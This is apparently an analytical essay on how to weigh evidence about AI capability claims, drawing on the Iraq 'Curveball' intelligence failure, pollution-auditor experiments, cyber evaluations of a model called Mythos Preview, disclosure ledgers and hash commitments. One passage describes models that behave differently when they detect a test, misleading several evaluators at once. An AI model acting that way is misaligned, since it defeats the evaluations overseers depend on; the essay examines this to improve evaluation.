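American intelligence on Iraq is such a case. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment for policymakers, stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for producing them. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found neither stockpiles nor mobile facilities. Two trailers that troops had captured were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen. The president asked the Silberman-Robb Commission to explain the error, which it did in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq.

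The estimate attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources. One of them, a fabricator code-named Curveball who had defected from Iraq, had supplied about 100 detailed reports, while two others had supplied one each. The agencies also used another defector, even though officials had judged months earlier that his information was fabricated. The commission observed that daily reports on one topic seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source. In terms of the formula, the correlation between Curveball's reports was close to 1, so a hundred of them carried about as much information as one.

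Few of the people involved knew how much depended on Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and refused to give the Americans direct access, although one American official met him in 2000. The service passed its notes to a Defense Department service, which saw its role as passing them on and did not try to check him. CIA analysts examined whether his story was technically plausible. The estimate then called him "credible", which most readers would take as a judgment of his reliability. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign service told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be inventing things. The officer thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the same conclusion. A second foreign service doubted Curveball but officially continued to back his reports, and its information also came from him.

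Other apparent corroboration came from elsewhere but hardly bore on the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reports that the CIA had satellite photographs of buildings on the farms where Curveball said the trucks were hidden. Analysts counted the photographs as corroboration, although they had found no sign of the production plants there. In *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, Leitenberg points to a line in an internal CIA message of December 2002: "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)."

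The contractors' replication showed only that Curveball's design could work. A liar with some engineering knowledge could also describe a workable design, so the result had a likelihood ratio not much above 1 for the claim that Iraq had built one. Similarly, outsiders who rerun an exploit published by an AI developer can confirm that it works but not who devised it.

The analysts also shared the assumption that Iraq would hide its weapons programmes, as it had done successfully before the 1991 Gulf War. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that the trailers supposedly used, analysts speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA took years of fruitless searches by inspectors as a sign that the facilities were well hidden. But by Bayes' rule, if finding the trailers would have made the claim more probable, failing to find them must have made it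 less probable, if only slightly.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the mistake when he told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had such weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he relied for this claim on CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from Curveball. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that a Senate committee later found that the estimate's judgments on Iraqi weapons overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts for a particular answer. The analysts agreed because they had started from the same assumption and were reading the same man's reports.

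### How AI evaluators come to share errors

Most of the ways AI evaluators come to share errors are just as innocent. Many evaluators run the same public benchmarks and inherit the same defects. For example, Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym tasks describe the software flaw to be reproduced too vaguely to identify it. That lowers the scores every evaluator gets, so a second evaluator who runs CyberGym will not expose the problem.

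Evaluators who test a model before its release also get it from the same developer, which chooses the checkpoint, decides how long they may use it, and may advise them on how to get the best results. If the developer gives all of them an early checkpoint or poor advice, they will all underestimate the model's capabilities.

The model itself can be a source of shared error. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. A model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test could mislead five honest evaluators in the same direction, even if they used different tasks.

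Developers also tend to choose who gets early access, and they may favour evaluators whose methods or opinions suit them. Letting developers veto publication is worse. Suppose a developer gives access to five of the evaluators described earlier, who err separately, and allows only favourable reports to appear. At least one evaluator would confirm a false claim 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) and a true one almost certainly. At least one confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 instead of 4. A reader who sees one favourable report therefore needs to know how many evaluators had access and whether each was free to publish. Evaluators told NPR that no standards exist for what their reports include or leave out.

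### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution must choose and pay auditors to measure their emissions every year. The scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

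*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to it, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new arrangement, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

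Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges'. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably had not taken all the measurements.

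Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings from auditors hired by the plants falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement reduced this share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

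These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong an auditor's report was as evidence of compliance. At plants that hired their own auditors, the colleges found that 44% of readings broke the limits. If the auditors never wrongly reported a violation, they passed 29/44, or about 65%, of the readings that they should have failed. Their reports of compliance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.65 = 1.5. Under the new arrangement, auditors passed only about 14% of such readings, which gives a ratio of about 7. Even if their errors were independent, five auditors hired by the plant would all have to report compliance to provide stronger evidence than one auditor under the new arrangement. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, since all five would have the same reason to please the plant.

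Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so the experiment does not show which had the most effect, and the results may not carry over to other industries. Many AI evaluators take no fee from developers, but they depend on developers for continued access, which can have a similar effect. The repeat measurements may be the most useful part to copy. For AI, that would mean giving a second evaluator the same checkpoint and settings for a random sample of tests, without telling the first evaluator which ones.

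### What AISI found

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had some of the independence that the plants' auditors lacked. Anthropic does not fund AISI, and AISI wrote its own tasks. But AISI depended on Anthropic for access, and it is part of a government that has its own motives.

One set of tests was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI also ran the model on a cyber range (a simulated computer network) called The Last Ones. Taking over the range requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

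Mythos Preview's three completions in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They are also weak evidence of a difference from Opus 4.6, which completed the range in none of its ten attempts. If the three completions were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The averages of 22 and 16 steps are better evidence because they also use the attempts that fell short, though the steps within an attempt depend on each other and so aren't separate trials.

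The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second range, an industrial simulation called Cooling Tower. That failure is weak evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network around the equipment.

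In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If nine completions fell at random among the two checkpoints' twenty attempts, the split would be at least that uneven about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more believable, since no model had completed that range before.

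### Disagreements that were not real

The two checkpoints help explain a dispute about whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which matches AISI's April result for Mythos Preview but is well below the May result. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that Anthropic had given its partners the stronger version. Epoch AI treats the early and later versions as separate models and finds that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5. People who called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal may therefore have been right about the version they were discussing.

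Easy tests produced the same confusion. AISI's main set of cyber tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight compute limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. When two models get nearly full marks, the test cannot show which is better. The gap between the models was large on harder benchmarks that appeared later, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

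When evaluators seem to contradict each other, a reader should first check whether they tested the same version and whether the test was hard enough to tell the models apart. Agreement can be misleading for the same reasons. Three evaluators who had all tested the early checkpoint, or had all used an easy benchmark, would have agreed that Mythos Preview was unexceptional.

### What Epoch's synthesis adds

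Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into a single index, which mostly measures how well models develop exploits, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the model was about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Even the low end of the Mythos Preview estimate is ahead of trend, but the size of the lead is quite uncertain.

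Epoch AI's index includes AISI's capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges, so Epoch and AISI should not be counted as two independent sources. The ranges contributed much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index. So did a benchmark that Anthropic created, on which Epoch gave the model 100% based on a one-line statement that it had exploited every flaw tested. Several other scores came from OpenAI's own reports on its models. ExploitBench is a more independent source, but its full test runs are public only for the other models, and Epoch had to take the summary scores for the later Mythos Preview from the benchmark's website. The index is still useful because it puts scattered results on one scale. For a reader who has already counted AISI's results, though, the index's agreement with them is weaker evidence than a new test of the same size would be.

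A better example of independent agreement is the speed of progress. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. The two organisations got similar answers using different tasks, but their errors could still be correlated, because both measured a task's length by how long it takes a human expert and both tested models from a few of the same companies.

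The evidence is harder to interpret for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview's capabilities may explain only part of the rise, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to use the model, so much more money was going into the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The partners' favourable reports are hard to interpret for the same reason, and the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, saw little improvement over earlier tools. Epoch concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

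Several tests, some of them substantially independent of Anthropic, support its claim of a large improvement in developing exploits. Its claim about discovery still needs to be tested in a comparison at equal cost.

### What the small models refuted

The Mythos sceptics' favourite evidence was an experiment by Stanislav Fort, in which eight small models all recognised a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, lists Bruce Schneier, Davi Ottenheimer, Rock Lambros, Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted it. Because all five cited the same experiment, their agreement on this point provides about as much evidence as the experiment alone.

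The eight models illustrate how agreement can be weak evidence. Two days after publication, following a reader's challenge, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he had also given six of the models the repaired code. Each model saw each version three times. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18, which a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* thought suggested a terrible ability to recognise safe code. Across the six models, a warning was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely for the flawed code as for the repaired code (a likelihood ratio of 18/12).

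Three of the six models flagged both versions of the code every time. Their agreement that the original was flawed carried no information, since they would have flagged sound code too. One model was right in all six of its runs, and its warning was stronger evidence than those three combined, though six runs on a single piece of code are very few. Fort acknowledged that his prompt had probably pushed the models toward reporting a problem. All of them received that prompt, and a shared source of error like this makes agreement weaker evidence.

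The small models' results on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw varied widely. One model produced a complete explanation of the flaw, and another labeled the code secure. Fort takes this as a sign that cybersecurity ability does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price, so a cheap model may do well on one task and badly on the next.

His results refute the idea that only a restricted, very large model can recognise the flaws that Anthropic showcased, but not Anthropic's claims about searching a large body of code, which Fort did not test, or about building exploits. When Fort described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none of the small models proposed the same solution. Several proposed alternatives, which he did not test. He accepts that Mythos Preview is better than the small models at inventing that kind of step, although he expects the gap to narrow once they have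 proper tools.

Fort's company, AISLE, also has a complete system for finding flaws, and he regards it as better evidence. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he objected that critics were confusing the small-model experiments with this system's record. Fort says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. This shows that Mythos Preview missed some flaws, but not which system is better, because almost any competent second search will find something the first one missed.

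AISLE later corrected the main weakness in its original test. AISLE's *System Over Model* tested whether its scanner flagged the flawed code but not the repaired version, and reported that some small open models were surprisingly good at this. AISLE sells the kind of system it argues matters more than the model, so this result needs outside confirmation as much as Anthropic's results do.

### Access and independence in late 2026

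After Mythos Preview, independent testing became harder in some respects. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, but did not release Mythos 5 itself to the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that automatic filters screened each request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flagged a request, the system refused to answer or passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic's own apps noted the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had been testing.

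Evaluators handled Fable 5's refusals in different ways and got very different results. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, scored the model at 93% on a test of graduate-level science when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, which put it in second place. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56% and the model dropped to 94th. Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, with about 8% of the tasks going to Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the system refused about 35% of the tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required permission to keep all users' prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its secret questions.

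None of these scores is wrong, but they measure different things. The blended score measures what a customer gets, and the score that counts refusals as failures measures how much the safeguards block. Neither measures what the underlying model could do in cybersecurity or biology, where Vals AI found that the system refused almost everything. If ten evaluators had all reported that Fable 5 could not help with a dangerous biology task, their agreement would have been good evidence about the filters but almost no evidence about what Mythos 5 could do.

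Evaluators with private access have a similar problem with time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. NPR reports that it narrowed the scope of its assessment and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Too little time makes every evaluator err toward missing an ability the model has, so it weakens their agreement that a capability is absent much more than their agreement that it is present.

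Evaluators also depend on developers in less visible ways. METR has disclosed that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It takes no other payment from them, but it shares a building with some of their staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field with only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR deserves some credit for disclosing them, since readers need to know about a conflict of interest to allow for it.

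No law requires outside evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers, and in September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Internal checks are often no stronger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers and gave seven of them zero for the role they gave internal audit.

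The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 211 adverse findings that might point to a safety hazard. This is evidence that developers don't suppress everything unfavourable, though some of the reports came from academics and government institutes, over whom developers may have had less influence. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company concerned had made no specific and proportionate public response. When a company changes its model because of a finding, readers have some reason to think the finding was correct, but in most of these cases they had no such evidence.

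The newest arrangement places evaluators inside the company. In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would take on this role with access much like an employee's, which could solve the problems of time and missing information. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and according to NPR the companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. The auditors in Gujarat could enter the plants and take their own measurements, but most of their reports on particulate pollution could not be trusted until somebody else chose them, paid them and checked a sample of their work.

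## Checks that reveal part of the evidence, or reveal it later

A developer that won't let outsiders test its model can still give them something to check. It can publish the cryptographic fingerprint of a secret document and release the document later, or let reviewers examine a sample of its findings. For some results, it can prove that it has an answer without showing how it got there. Anthropic published fingerprints of secret documents and commissioned sample reviews for Mythos Preview, and by November 2026 outsiders could judge both against seven months of results.

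### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different string. In April, Carlini and colleagues ran a hash function called SHA-3-224, which produces 56 characters, on 15 documents about flaws or exploits they could not yet describe. They published the strings in their post and promised to replace each one later with a link to the document. Readers can then run the function on the document and compare the result with the string from April.

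Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, so printing the string does not reveal the document unless its contents are easy to guess. If a company sealed only the word "yes", readers could compute the strings for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the document before hashing it.

The company also cannot swap in a different document later, because it would need two documents that produce the same string. The company could write both in advance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to find any matching pair. For SHA-3-224, that takes about 2¹¹² attempts, or roughly 160 million years on a machine making a billion billion attempts per second.

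Opening a commitment therefore proves that the document already existed in the same form when the string was published. Without that proof, a developer could wait for other people to find flaws and then claim to have known about them in April. But readers can't tell from the string alone what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues note that their files "could be empty".

If an open document includes a working demonstration, experts can run it and confirm that the flaw is real. They still have to judge how severe the flaw is, and they cannot tell how much of the work the model did or how many attempts failed.

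A developer could also seal ten different predictions and open only the one that came true. Readers can guard against this by insisting on a complete list in advance. For example, Carlini and colleagues' appendix lists all 15 strings and commits Anthropic to releasing every document, so readers will be able to tell if any stay sealed.

### What the deadline adds

Anthropic promised to open each commitment within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. On 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, the post still showed all 15 strings and none of the documents, although one document described a flaw that had become public the morning the post appeared. Anthropic may not have missed a deadline, because the post does not give the date of each report. For any flaw reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. It is unclear whether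 Anthropic has opened any of the 15 since July.

When Anthropic printed the strings, they were almost no evidence that its model was capable, because a developer with 15 empty files could have printed 15 strings just as easily. With a deadline for opening the documents, a failure to open them also becomes evidence. Suppose that a developer with genuine documents opens them on time in 90% of cases, with slow repairs causing the other 10%, and that a bluffer produces something passable on time in 20%. Opening on time then has a likelihood ratio of 90/20 = 4.5, which should move a reader from 50% confidence that the documents are genuine to 82%. Missing the deadline has a ratio of 10/80 = 1/8, which should move the same reader from 50% to 11%. Without a deadline, the developer could cite safety indefinitely and the reader would stay near 50%.

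Exceptions to a publication deadline make a missed deadline weaker evidence against a claim. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that the company's disclosure policy combined a 90-day publication window with a 45-day wait after patches, 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. If such exceptions let developers with genuine claims miss the deadline 40% of the time, and developers with false claims miss it 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 40/80 = 1/2. A missed deadline then lowers a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 33%, instead of to 11%.

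### A public ledger of sealed findings

In May, Anthropic began publishing a much longer list of commitments, which it calls a disclosure ledger. Each entry is the hash of a standard document. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document contains the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, with blanks for anything unknown at the time. When the disclosure window closes, readers can download the document and check it against the hash. Anthropic says that it never removes a hash and that it marks withdrawn entries. These rules make it harder to hide failures, but only among findings that are entered in the ledger.

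The dates in the ledger are less secure than the documents. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that an entry existed by the date somebody outside the company saw it. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public security mailing list on 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) noted that the company then claimed to have disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities. His message fixes the date of that total, but not of the individual entries.

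The ledger has made more of the evidence public. In April, Anthropic had published no full list of its findings, so VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, had to search a public database for Anthropic's name. It found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers. By November, the dashboard listed about 95 public records from the open-source programme, including the FreeBSD flaw that was missing from the ledger in June. These entries don't open the April commitments, because each April string matches only the exact document that Anthropic hashed.

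### What 198 reports can support

Reviewing a sample can tell readers something about the findings that remain secret if the sample resembles the rest. In April, Carlini and colleagues used 198 reviewed reports to project over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Contractors agreed with the model's ratings in 89% of the reviewed reports. If the 198 had been a random sample, that result would put the true agreement rate between about 84% and 93%, which is precise enough for a rough projection.

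The larger uncertainty comes from how Anthropic ran the review. It put the most severe findings first, paid the reviewers, and does not say in its post whether they saw the model's rating before choosing their own. Payment probably did less harm here than in the pollution audits in Gujarat, because confirmed reports go to the software's maintainers, who would notice if the reviewers had approved nonsense.

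A larger review in May gave a less favorable result. By then, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and six outside firms had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real flaws, but the reviewers confirmed only 1,094, or 62%, as high or critical. Anthropic therefore projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be high or critical.

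That projection still assumes that the other 4,450 findings resemble the ones the reviewers saw. If only half as many of them deserved the rating as projected, the total would be about 2,480. It would fall below 2,000 only if fewer than about 20% of the unreviewed findings were serious. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws is therefore much better supported than any exact number.

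The April projection was weakest for critical flaws. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) compares the ratings that Claude and the outside firms gave to 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases, almost the same as in April. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. They raised 19 others to critical, which brought their total to 189. If the April findings followed the same pattern, the firms would rate only about 630 findings critical for every thousand that the model did. Overall agreement is much higher because Claude rated most of the findings high, and the firms agreed with 96% of those ratings.

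Even the 88.0% may be too favourable. The comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises reporting critical and high-severity flaws, so findings that the firms downgraded are probably less likely to appear there. This might explain why the firms upheld a rating of high or critical for 96% of the findings in the comparison, while reviewers in May had upheld it for only 62%.

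Maintainers were even harsher in their ratings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model cannot see. Some maintainers may also prefer to play down flaws in their own software. But they know how people use their software, and they have little reason to please Anthropic.

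In October, Anthropic announced a far larger number. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company's partners had found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July, while its own open-source scanning had found 5,500 by October. The partners' figure, about 96% of the combined total, came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and outsiders cannot check their answers against a public ledger. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, but the partners that found the most vulnerabilities may also have been the most willing to answer.

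### What the November audit found

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, audited the ledger again on 9 November. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate findings from its models, of which 7,349 (19.4%) were in the ledger. Garrity sorted them by status.

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of ledger | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
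| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 66.2% | Not settled |
| Duplicate of another Anthropic finding | 1,654 | 22.5% | May be real, but should not count twice |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 5.7% | Retracted, already known, or entered again after an edit |
| Fixed | 217 | 3.0% | Strong evidence that something was wrong |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 2.6% | Not settled |

Several of the article's other figures need correcting. It says that almost 13% of the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn had gone to maintainers and were awaiting a fix. The correct share is 92%, and the entries awaiting a fix make up roughly 13% of all 37,966 candidates. The article says that the 217 fixed flaws are less than 0.5% of the candidates, but they are 0.57%. It also counts 1,668 new duplicates since September, more than the ledger's total number of duplicates. Garrity had counted two in September,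 so the increase should be 1,652.

The article's statement that all 5,276 entries "have been validated" is more misleading. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 findings that no outside firm had checked, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic warns that these findings may include false positives.

The share of all 37,966 entries marked as fixed is a poor measure of accuracy, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the 5,083 entries that had reached maintainers, 217 (4.3%) were marked as fixed. Anthropic's own count is 629 patched flaws, or 12.4% of those it had reported. In September, Garrity found a similar gap, with 202 fixed entries in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully.

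These counts also show different trends. Garrity concluded in November that repairs had stalled, because the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. Over the same period, Anthropic's count rose by 208. Until the company explains the gap, readers can't tell whether repairs have nearly stopped or the ledger is out of date.

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about data in which almost nothing had a patch, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. His objection to the secrecy is fair, but the lack of patches has an ordinary explanation. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Each patch took about two weeks on average, and some maintainers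 had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Only people who have examined the findings can provide evidence that some are not real. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and rejected 367, or 5.8%, which leaves the 94.2% "true positive rate" that Anthropic advertises. Garrity questioned how that rate could be right when the ledger contained so many duplicates. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, along with flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate therefore measures how often the firms found a real problem in the code, even if it was already known or hardly mattered. It excludes the roughly 31,600 candidates that the firms have not reviewed.

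### curl, radare2 and Firefox

Maintainers' experiences differ widely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos early on. Garrity recounts that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. Stenberg later received 45 more reports through Glasswing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he had analysed 34 of them by 6 November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities, which leaves nine with neither verdict.

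The maintainer of radare2, an open-source tool for analysing compiled programs, had almost the opposite experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes that he received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner and found no false positives. He was impressed that so many bugs remained, because he had already fixed those that an OpenAI security programme helped him find earlier in the year. He fixed about 200 in four days, with help from other AI models. Anthropic's proposed patches often needed rework because they treated a symptom or left similar bugs in nearby code.

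The two maintainers may have been counting different things. A report can describe a real bug that is not a vulnerability, for instance because no attacker could reach it. Stenberg's 19 rejections may include some of these. The programs also differ in that experts have audited curl heavily, while one person maintains most of radare2's million lines of code as a hobby.

A much larger share of a scanner's alarms can be false when there are fewer flaws left to find. Suppose that a scanner flags 80% of flawed pieces of code and one in a thousand sound ones. In a program with 10,000 pieces, 100 of them flawed, it raises about 80 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 89% are correct. In a better-audited program of the same size with only five flawed pieces, it raises about four correct alarms and 10 false ones, so only 29% are correct. The results from either curl or radare2 therefore can't establish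 how accurate the model is across all 37,966 candidates.

Mozilla's results are stronger evidence that the model can find many flaws in software that experts have already examined. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. By pancake's estimate, the fixes took over 100 developers roughly two months. Developers who spend that long repairing their own product have good reason to reject false reports. The comparison between the models is less certain, because Mozilla may have put more time and computing into the later search.

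### Proving a result without showing it

Some results are easy to check because they either work or they don't. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Mythos Preview had developed, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither threatened a system in use, so the company published both in full. The HAWK attack came with code that people could run. The AES attack was too slow for anyone to carry out. The model had devised it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

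Anthropic also described the human contribution, which outsiders cannot work out from the attacks. One of its researchers had occasionally guided the work on HAWK, and the company quoted the few prompts it had used during the main work on AES.

The owner of an attack that recovers secret keys could show a sceptic that it works without revealing how. The sceptic would choose a key at random and hand over only messages encrypted with it. If the owner returned the right key, it could not plausibly be luck, since a typical key has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

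A zero-knowledge proof applies this idea more generally. It lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers have a likelihood ratio of about a million. They would raise a reader's confidence that the colours differ from 1% to 99.99%, and the man still would not know which ball is red.

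Cryptographers can build similar proofs about computer programs. A research group could publish the hash of a secret attack program and prove that the program gives correct answers on randomly chosen test cases within a stated number of steps. This could work even for an attack that needs a future quantum computer, if ordinary computers can check the program's arithmetic. Readers would learn how large a machine the attack requires without receiving the attack. They would still have to judge how soon anyone could build one.

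### Why a general capability is harder to prove

A proof of this kind needs a statement that a computer can check. A computer can check "this program recovers the key", but not "this model surpasses all but the most skilled humans", because somebody first has to choose the tasks, the human opponents and the budget. The developer could instead prove that its model achieved a certain score on a test. A valid proof could still mislead if the developer chose the test itself, or ran fifty tests and proved only the best result.

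*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties in verifying a model evaluation: ensuring that it uses the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and ensuring that it is effective. Hash commitments help with the first. A developer can publish the hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and an evaluator can publish the hash of its secret tasks, so neither can make substitutions afterwards.

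To protect both sides' secrets, Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. The developer would not see the tasks, the evaluator would not see the weights, and both would receive the score. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against a determined government.

They are least confident that the evaluation itself would work, because the science of testing models is still young. A sealed chip could certify that a model failed a test with one set of prompts and tools, but not that it would fail with better ones.

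## Track records of developers and evaluators

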